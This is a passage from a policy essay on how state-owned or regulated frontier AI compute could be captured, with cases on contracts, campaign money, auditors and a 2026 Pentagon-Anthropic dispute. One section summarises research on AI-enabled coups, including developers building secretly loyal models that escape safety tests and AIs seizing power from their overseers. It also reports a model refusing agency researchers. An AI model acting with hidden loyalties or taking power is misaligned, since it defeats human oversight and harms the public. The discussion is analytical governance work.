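Jobs for supporters would matter less than at a power company, because a data centre employs few people for its cost. Access to chips would be the more valuable favour. Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid, since many of the people who understand frontier training work for the firms and universities that would apply for access. Experts on the committee reviewing applications would be judging former colleagues and possible employers, but without experts the committee would depend on what applicants told it.

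Staff may not need a senior post to misuse state-owned compute. In 2018, Russian authorities detained engineers at the state nuclear weapons centre in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. This is an observed case of corruption, though a petty one. An engineer who secretly ran jobs for a politician would be harder to catch if they looked like the cluster's normal work.

### Contracts

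A state that built its own cluster would still buy its chips from Nvidia or one of a few rivals, and those firms would keep lobbying. Nvidia is the most likely supplier, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged governments for several years to build "sovereign AI", meaning their own computing capacity and models.

Suppose the state builds the $10 billion cluster described earlier, with $6 billion of chips. A supplier that persuades the state to pay 5% more for the chips gains $300 million. An open tender would not prevent this if only one firm could meet the specification. For example, officials might require the new chips to run software written for Nvidia's. This could be sensible, because rewriting software takes time, or it could be a way to exclude a cheaper rival. Odebrecht bribed officials to write entry conditions that excluded its competitors, so a chip supplier might try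 the same.

A government also has other business with these suppliers. The United States licenses Nvidia's exports to China and, Kalash notes, has experimented with taking a share of the revenue from strategic chip exports. A supplier could offer a discount on a public cluster in return for an export licence, and the discount would look like good value in the accounts. This trade is speculative.

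### Political money and cheap chips

Governments would probably lend some of their chips below the market price, since helping users who cannot afford that price is a common reason to own a cluster. Suppose a state lends 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each when the market price is $3. A year has 8,760 hours, so the borrower saves

10,000 × 8,760 × $1 = $87.6 million.

The borrower gets this rent by winning the allocation, whatever it then does with the chips. Applicants will therefore compete for the allocation with lobbyists, donations and promises of jobs. If a later job worth an extra $1.5 million over ten years could sway an official, as in the earlier utility commissioner example, the job would cost the winner less than 2% of the rent.

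The economist Gordon Tullock's model of such contests gives a rough idea of how much applicants would spend. Each applicant's chance of winning equals its share of everything that all the applicants spend on influence. If one spends x, the others together spend X, and the prize is V, its expected gain is

V × x/(x + X) − x.

Each applicant raises its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. With n identical applicants, each then spends V(n − 1)/n², where V is the value of the prize. Five applicants competing for a prize worth $87.6 million would spend about $14 million each, or $70 million in total. Two would spend about $44 million in total. The model ignores the applications' merit. A state that judged merit well would leave applicants less reason to pay for influence, though any money they still spent on lobbyists would produce no research.

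A ban on reselling the chips would not remove the economic rent. A company that already leases 10,000 chips could move its work to the state's cluster, cancel its own contract and keep the saving. A ruling party could reward donors this way without making a payment an auditor could trace. Well-connected households captured cheap piped water in much the same way in the African cities that Auriol and Blanc studied. The general danger is therefore inferred from utilities, and the sums here are illustrative.

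### Enforcement by a state with several roles

Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly act as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless clear institutional barriers separate the roles. Strict enforcement would work against the government's own interests in most of these roles. As a shareholder, it would lose money if it broke up a profitable firm. As a customer, it might lose a service its ministries used every day. As a regulator, it might have to admit it had approved an unsafe model.

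If the government held the $70 billion stake in OpenAI described earlier, it would lose $7 billion from a competition remedy that cut the company's value by a tenth. If it owned the whole company, it would lose $140 billion. Consumers might gain more than that from competition, but their gain would not appear in the government's accounts.

Kalash would therefore attach strict conditions to any stake. The company would get no immunity from competition law, no waiver of liability and no exemption from safety rules, and it would have to compete for public contracts like any other firm. He also opposes automatic rescues, because taxpayers might cover the losses after private investors had taken the profits. Kalash is writing about small stakes, so the claim that the conflict would grow with full ownership is an inference. Konisky and Teodoro's finding that regulators fined public polluters less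 often than private ones supports it.

This conflict has occurred in the American nuclear programme. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. In 1989, FBI agents searched for evidence of environmental crimes in a raid on Rocky Flats, a federally owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, later pleaded guilty. One part of the government eventually enforced the law against another part's contractor, but the plant had been operating since the early 1950s.

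### Power without people

Someone who captures a power company can take its money, give jobs to supporters or cut off enemies. Capturing advanced AI poses a further risk that has no precedent among utilities, because the AI might do much of the state's own work, including planning, surveillance and some fighting, with few human staff.

Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building in Moscow. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could weaken this check. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Second, a model's developers could make it secretly loyal to them, and this loyalty would escape safety tests and persist after the army or the civil service adopted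 the model. Third, a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion until nobody could stop them.

Suppose a plot needs 500 officers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is less than 1%. If ten people and many obedient AI systems are enough, that chance is about 90%. The first figure is too low because real conspirators do not decide independently, and fear or loyalty can silence a whole department. But replacing people with machines would still remove many possible witnesses.

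A head of government already commands the armed forces, and state ownership of the cluster would also give that person control of the AI systems that might replace those forces. A private executive would lose the chance to build a secretly loyal model and sell it to the army, although the managers of a state project could do the same. On this argument, public ownership reduces the danger from private executives and increases the danger from heads of government, but the relative size of the two dangers is speculative.

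A common objection is that AI cannot yet replace an army or a civil service, may not do so for a long time, and would be introduced gradually enough for courts and legislatures to react. Another is that developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened soldiers do. That would help only if someone other than the would-be usurper controlled the training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules on what AI may do for officials, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

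A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* warned that a coup leader would have to trust AI systems with great power while having few people to supervise them, so systems with aims of their own could take the power for themselves. The commenter conceded that an AI handing power to the person who gave the orders would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

### One national project or several

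The argument about coups is relevant to a wider debate over whether Western governments should merge their leading AI developers into one project. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would begin some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect AGI from Chinese spies, and that elected leaders bound by a constitution, rather than private executives, should control it. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with defence contractors more than outright nationalisation.

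According to Futurism, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that a government project might be a better way to build AGI, though he did not think one was very likely on the current trajectory.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written mainly by Davidson and Hadshar, compares one project with several on three questions and reaches a different conclusion.

| Question | Why one project might help | Why it might not |
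|---|---|---|
| Racing | Western developers would no longer compete to be first | China might speed up in response, and regulation could slow several firms as well |
| Theft of models | There would be fewer systems to defend, with more government help | A bigger prize could attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | Designers could build in checks and balances | No rival would have the skill and the motive to expose misconduct |

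Davidson and Hadshar think that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain. Without competitors, a project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and the government could more easily keep them to itself. The government might let private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but a leader could later cancel that policy. They mainly challenge supporters of a single project to explain what would make it obey its checks and balances once it became extremely powerful.

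One objection to their conclusion is that every additional project is another chance to build something dangerous. If each project independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, five projects would carry a risk of about 23%. A single project might also move more slowly, which would help if safety research needed more time. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

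These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, and Forethought labels its paper a rough research note. The paper's argument about misconduct is the easiest to connect with evidence from utilities, because rivals and former insiders have exposed failures that official supervisors missed. Its case for having several projects is weaker if they all depend on the same government for contracts and permits.

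### What the Pentagon could do without owning Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is evidence of the power a state has over an AI company it does not own. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

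On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel firms to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic said the government had never before used the risk label against an American company.

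After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the formal designation that followed as much narrower, covering only Claude's use in Pentagon contracts. Even so, Anthropic gave a court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, so the government's leverage came largely from other suppliers that depended on government contracts.

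Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts that civilian agencies also dropped Anthropic's products and competitors moved in. Two courts, applying different laws, then reached opposite results on the supply chain designation.

| | District court, California (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
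| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Main reasoning | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation |

Rita Lin, the California judge, found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and noted that officials kept negotiating with the company after calling it a risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)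 reports that Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, objected that openly enforcing contract restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covered.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive (*The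 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The government had a serious argument for controlling how it used Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Elected leaders also have a better claim than a company's executives to decide military policy. These arguments support choosing another supplier, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but they do not by themselves justify punishing the company that refused.

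State ownership would have made such a refusal much less likely to become public. Anthropic could refuse, explain its reasons to the press and sue. Managers of a state cluster given the same demand could object or resign, but they would have no contract to enforce, and their successors might comply. This is an inference from utilities, where ministers have replaced uncooperative managers. Only the law would then limit what the state did with its models, and Anthropic was concerned that existing law had not anticipated surveillance using AI.

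### Safeguards for state-owned compute

Kalash proposes a passive, ring-fenced fund, which would suit a minority stake because it would separate the official who wants a higher share price from the one who enforces safety rules. It would help less with a cluster that the state owned outright, because officials would still have to decide what to build and who could use it. It also would not have changed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, because the Pentagon relied on contracts and a blacklist. Kalash would also require audit trails for public contracts.

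Some of Kalash's other proposals would also create favours to distribute. He suggests that AI firms could repay public support with affordable computing credits for start-ups and universities. Without clear rules on who receives them, applicants would lobby for these credits as they would for the 10,000 cheap chips.

Published allocation rules could reduce that rent or make it harder to win by influence. The state could charge companies the market price and reserve discounted chips for universities. It could also split the discounted chips into 100 smaller grants, each worth $876,000 in the earlier example, and draw lots among applicants who met a published standard. Applicants could then use influence only to shape the standard or to get approved under it. But training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, so small grants would not suit the most ambitious projects.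 A committee would have to choose among those.

The state could publish who received chips, how many hours they used, what they paid, and which committee members had ties to them. For classified work, it could publish at least the total hours. If the classified share of hours rose from 10% to 60% in a year, legislators would know to ask why, even without knowing what the chips had done.

Legislators also need access to the details and help understanding them. In 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few members of Congress on a secret surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Cheney afterwards that he could not evaluate the programme, partly because he could not consult staff or lawyers. A better model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. Its technical experts can inspect secret weapons sites, but it can only recommend changes.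 A board for AI would also need the power to halt dangerous work.

Judges would face a similar difficulty. At the hearing on Anthropic's case, an appeals judge called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judges who cannot assess a system are likely to defer to the officials who run it. Independent technical advisers with security clearance would help, as would recording the orders given to government AI systems in a log that the operator could not alter. A secret court would not be enough if it heard only from the government. The court that approves American intelligence surveillance granted more than 99% of applications in its first three decades, though officials had changed or withdrawn some requests before a final decision.

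Several public owners could check one another. Forethought has discussed an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964 and privatised in 2001. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. A jointly owned compute cluster could follow the same model, with a cap on the largest member's votes.

Suppose any unusual use of the cluster needed the consent of three owners, and insiders had a 20% chance of persuading each one to approve an abuse. If the owners decided independently, the chance that all three would approve would be 0.8%. But if each had a 10% chance of blocking a legitimate request, about 27% of those requests would fail. The owners might also trade favours, which would make the chance of all three approving an abuse much higher than 0.8%. And if the cluster stood in one owner's territory, that government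 could send in troops, so the other owners' votes would offer little protection unless they had copies of the models or clusters of their own.

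## Capture channels if private frontier compute is regulated as a monopoly

No government regulates the prices or profits of frontier compute the way a state commission regulates those of a power company, so the observed evidence comes from AI companies' dealings with lawmakers and safety regulators, and from data centres that buy power from regulated utilities. Most claims about a future compute commission are inferred from experience with utilities. A few are speculative because they assume that armies, banks and hospitals will depend on AI far more than they do now.

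### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their investors funded rival campaign groups before the November 2026 congressional elections. Most are super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must report their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, supports stricter oversight. The sums raised below come from official filings reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

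| Group | Raised | Spent | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

Meta has its own groups, such as the American Technology Excellence Project, which work mainly on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through them.

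Leading the Future has a high success rate largely because it chose safe seats. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of the riskier bets failed. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

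The industry's best-known victory is also hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and he lost a Democratic primary in June. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone does not explain his loss. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats with Public First's help.

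Counting wins may miss the main effect, because a legislator who saw $8 million go into attacks on Bores may decide to leave AI alone, and nobody would record that decision. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth, whose Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big technology companies, told WIRED that intimidation was the aim. The same article cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. Stigler's theory depends on inattentive voters. These voters were paying attention, but they would probably follow a hearing on how fast a cloud company may depreciate its chips less closely.

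Anthropic's money is an important difference from FirstEnergy's campaign in Ohio, because a utility rarely faces an opponent as rich as itself. But that money is a check only where the companies disagree. Both sides would gain from cheap power for data centres or protection from lawsuits, so neither has an obvious reason to fund the opposition on those questions, though this is an inference from their interests. The public also cannot identify all the donors, because Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming who paid.

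### What the regulator would have to borrow

A commission that regulates a grid can hire engineers who have worked on other grids, but few people have trained a frontier model. Most of them work for a handful of companies that pay far more than a government does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise will turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

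The regulator would also need access to the models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access, but the signed order reduced this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If testers take three weeks to find a weakness and the company takes two to fix it, a month leaves no time to test the repair. The reason for the cut is less certain. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, for the account that Trump delayed signing after industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, objected.

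Testing takes computing power too. At $3 per chip per hour, running 2,000 chips for three months would cost about $13 million. An agency with a $10 million testing budget would have to shrink the test or ask the company it regulates for free use of chips, which would give the company some say over what the agency could discover.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is an early study of industry influence on AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence.

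| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The industry's status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts measure how many of the experts shared a concern, not how often companies used a channel or whether it changed a policy. With only 17 interviews, the gap between nine and seven means very little. The study also predates the super PACs, which might have pushed political money higher on the list.

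Public comments leave a written record, unlike conversations with an engineer on loan from a company. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how these comments bring evidence to regulators. It cites 2006 work by Jason and Susan Yackee, who found that American agencies were more likely to change draft rules in the direction business commenters wanted than in the direction others wanted.

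### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, and by late 2026 three sets of American rules provided for them. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. California passed SB 813, which creates a voluntary credential for expert auditors, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of all AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier-model developers with revenue over $500 million to undergo annual audits.

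| | White House accord | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have an audit? | It has promised one, with no legal penalty | No | Yes, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, from registered auditors only from 2029 | The developer |
| Who pays? | The text does not say | The developer may, at market rates | The developer |
| Limits on conflicts of interest | "Independent", undefined | Fees for credentialed auditors cannot depend on the result; no auditor may review its own work | No financial interest in the developer; fees cannot depend on the result |
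| Who receives the findings? | A committee of the board | No general duty to publish; auditors keep reports for ten years | The state gets the full report and the public a redacted one |

A developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor the following year. If an auditor makes $600,000 a year in profit on a contract and expects to keep it for five years, a harsh first report could cost it $2.4 million over the remaining four. Neither state's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes that pressure.

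An experiment with pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how large the effect can be (Duflo et al., *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Later they also paid for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the method of payment mattered. The risk from an AI model is also much harder to measure than pollution from a chimney, which probably gives auditors more room to favour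 the company.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that under the accord two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and that an auditor might be reviewing controls it had helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors and independent checks on audit quality. The gap she describes is real, though her firm would profit from rules that kept out less established competitors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies that signed the accord are also to meet regularly to set its standards.

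California's law directly addresses Desai's example. It also bars auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with the company while they are auditing it, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The prospect of a job afterwards remains, as it does for utility commissioners. No one who worked on the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months may take part in the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

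Auditors have stronger access rights in Illinois. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though they may impose security and confidentiality rules. An auditor with those rights could discover withheld reviews like the Post Office's. Its findings would still be less reliable than those of an auditor assigned by the state and paid from a levy on all developers. Illinois already charges large developers towards the cost of running its law, so such a levy would not be new.

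### Secret deals over land and power

Frontier data centres already deal with a regulated private monopoly when they connect to an investor-owned grid. Secrecy often begins earlier, when the developer asks local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before it reveals who will use the site. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centres built or planned had signed one. Developers reasonably fear that landowners will raise their prices if they know who is buying. But residents may not learn who will use the site, or how much water and power it will need, until the council is ready to vote.

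In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop The Oregonian newspaper from obtaining figures on Google's water use, arguing that they were Google's trade secret. The city gave up the following year, and the figures showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of its water.

Power contracts involve more money. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings about data centres' rates and found that utilities often negotiate special contracts with data centres, then ask commissions to approve them with the important terms confidential. A new customer lets the utility expand its asset base, and if the contract price is too low, the utility can try to recover the difference from its other customers.

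The $100 million substation in the earlier example costs customers $11.5 million in its first year. If a utility builds it for a data centre that pays $8 million a year towards it under a secret contract, the town's 100,000 households could each pay $35 that year to cover the rest. If the data centre closes after 15 years, $62.5 million of the cost will still be on the utility's books, or $625 per household. This second risk is one reason critics objected to the three gas plants that Louisiana's commission approved in 2025 to supply a Meta data centre. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, but gas plants usually last much longer.

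Martin and Peskoe are sceptical of utilities' claims that they shield other customers from these costs, but they cannot calculate the total transfer because the contract terms are confidential. Data centres may also make power cheaper. A contract worth $14 million a year would more than cover the substation and could cut each household's bill by $25. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. This is somewhat reassuring about growth in general, but state averages cannot show whether a particular contract was fair.

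Publishing one tariff for all large customers would make hidden discounts much harder to arrange. In 2025 Ohio's commission ordered new data centres in American Electric Power's area to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This reduces the costs households could face if a project shrinks or leaves early, but only while the commitment lasts. Costs that utilities share across a region need separate treatment.

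Secrecy extends to the federal review of models. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House to publish the framework behind its June order (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A government has good reason to hide weaknesses testers find in a model, but less reason to hide the review criteria. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were more lenient with a friendly company.

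### Costs that the company pays itself

If a commission based compute prices on costs, it would have to check purchases between companies with the same owner. Google, for example, designs AI chips that its own cloud business uses. If a cluster's chips cost $5.5 billion, including a normal profit, and the regulated cloud business recorded them at $6 billion, customers would eventually repay the extra $500 million. At an allowed return of 9%, they would also pay $45 million in the first year on money the group never spent.

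This danger is inferred from utility holding companies. A chip the company did not sell to others would have no market price, but the regulator could use rental prices for computing time as a rough check, as long as enough competing firms still rented out computing time.

### Fining or closing a firm that others need

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's strictest duties. A larger fine would have more effect on a profitable company than fines had on Thames Water, but some AI developers lose money and depend on investors, who might ask for leniency in return for new funds.

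Officials may also hesitate because they want the industry to succeed. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) boasts that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. In Washington, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which could bring a case against an AI company, helps lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose purpose is to keep America ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission once combined promotion and regulation in much the same way. This conflict of roles has been observed, but it doesn't prove that either government has been lenient.

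A government's ability to shut down a company depends on how much spare capacity the company's rivals have. If four companies each serve a quarter of the market and each can expand by 10%, three of them could take on only 30% of the fourth's customers. A true monopoly's customers would have no other supplier. Federal agencies replaced Anthropic's products with competitors' during its dispute with the Pentagon, so a ban on one supplier is feasible today, though the government might be slower to close a supplier that was useful and obedient. Armed forces might become unable to work without one particular AI supplier, but this is still speculative.

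In November an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A threat to shut down one model is more credible than a threat to close a company, because customers may be able to go back to an older version. The group also recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout development. The legislature would have to act on most of these recommendations.

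Expectations of a rescue would also weaken enforcement. In October House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends in a crash. A resolution cannot bind a later Congress, which might face the collapse of a company whose services thousands of other companies used. A procedure like Britain's special administration would be more useful, because it would keep the failed company's data centres running.

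### Rules that suit the largest firms

A company can oppose regulation in general and still benefit from a particular rule. Once it expects some law to pass, it has reason to support the version that costs its rivals more. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with sales of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of $100 million spends 10%. Stigler thought industries valued this kind of entry barrier most.

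OpenAI supported both California audit laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI has also endorsed the template shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). This public support is consistent with an attempt to burden smaller rivals, a wish to avoid 50 different state laws, or a sincere concern about safety.

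The contents of a law are better evidence of capture than a company's reasons for backing it. Illinois exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from the audit, so the smaller company in the example would not pay for one. That weakens the case for calling the law a barrier to entry. A licence for every cluster above a certain size would be more worrying, especially if existing owners helped write the conditions. SB 813 requires California's working groups on audit standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Their knowledge will be valuable, but the law does not require a seat for a start-up or a customer.

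The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put some goals too far ahead of others. The campaign spending and the shortened federal review fit that concern better than a conspiracy to keep out start-ups. Exclusion of start-ups could become a bigger concern if a government began to treat frontier compute as a monopoly, because price regulation often comes with control over who can enter the market.

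### Rivals, private regulators and courts

Competitors are the most promising outside check. They understand the technology, can test one another's products and gain customers when a rival's failure becomes public. But they may also agree to keep quiet about problems they share. Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If one company controlled a bottleneck, it would have no direct competitor to expose its failures, so this check is weakest where monopoly regulation would be most justified.

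In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license and oversee several private bodies, which would do most of the regulating. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that a central regulator could fall under the influence of AI companies, or of doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. Capturing one of several private bodies would bring less power than capturing the only regulator.

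Developers might choose the most lenient of the licensed private bodies. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The government could withdraw a lax body's licence, but it would need expertise to recognise laxity, and a shortage of expertise is a main reason for using private bodies. Competition would work better if the state assigned developers to the bodies and used random rechecks to decide which bodies kept their licences, so that they competed to find faults.

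Ball's idea has begun to influence legislation. A draft federal bill described in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) would license verifiers, which developers would then hire. California's version, SB 813, gives a company less in return than Ball proposed. An audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it, so a victim can still argue that the auditor missed something.

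Courts can force the release of documents that an auditor never saw, as happened in the postmasters' case. But they act late, and a customer who has paid slightly too much for computing time is unlikely to sue. Journalists can be faster. Outsiders know that officials cut the 90-day review from the federal order because Politico published the draft that included it. Whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws may bring out more such information, but employees can report only what they can see from their own part of the company.

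### Paying for an independent regulator

Many of these safeguards depend on a regulator that can check a company's claims without the company's help. A levy of $5 million a year on each of six large companies would raise $30 million, enough to run the $13 million test twice. If a law set the levy by formula, a legislator who had received campaign money from the industry could not quietly cut the budget after an unwelcome finding. The regulator could run tests on a public cluster, so companies would not know in advance what it was looking for.

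Paying above the civil service scale would only partly solve the staffing problem, because an agency could still lose its best engineers to companies offering shares. Sharing inspectors among several states would help, as would short postings from universities, provided that the inspectors disclosed any research funding from the companies they examined.

If the commission also set prices, it should keep the cost of campaign spending and lobbying out of what customers pay, as American utility regulators try to do. Donors to Leading the Future and Public First currently bear the cost of that spending themselves.
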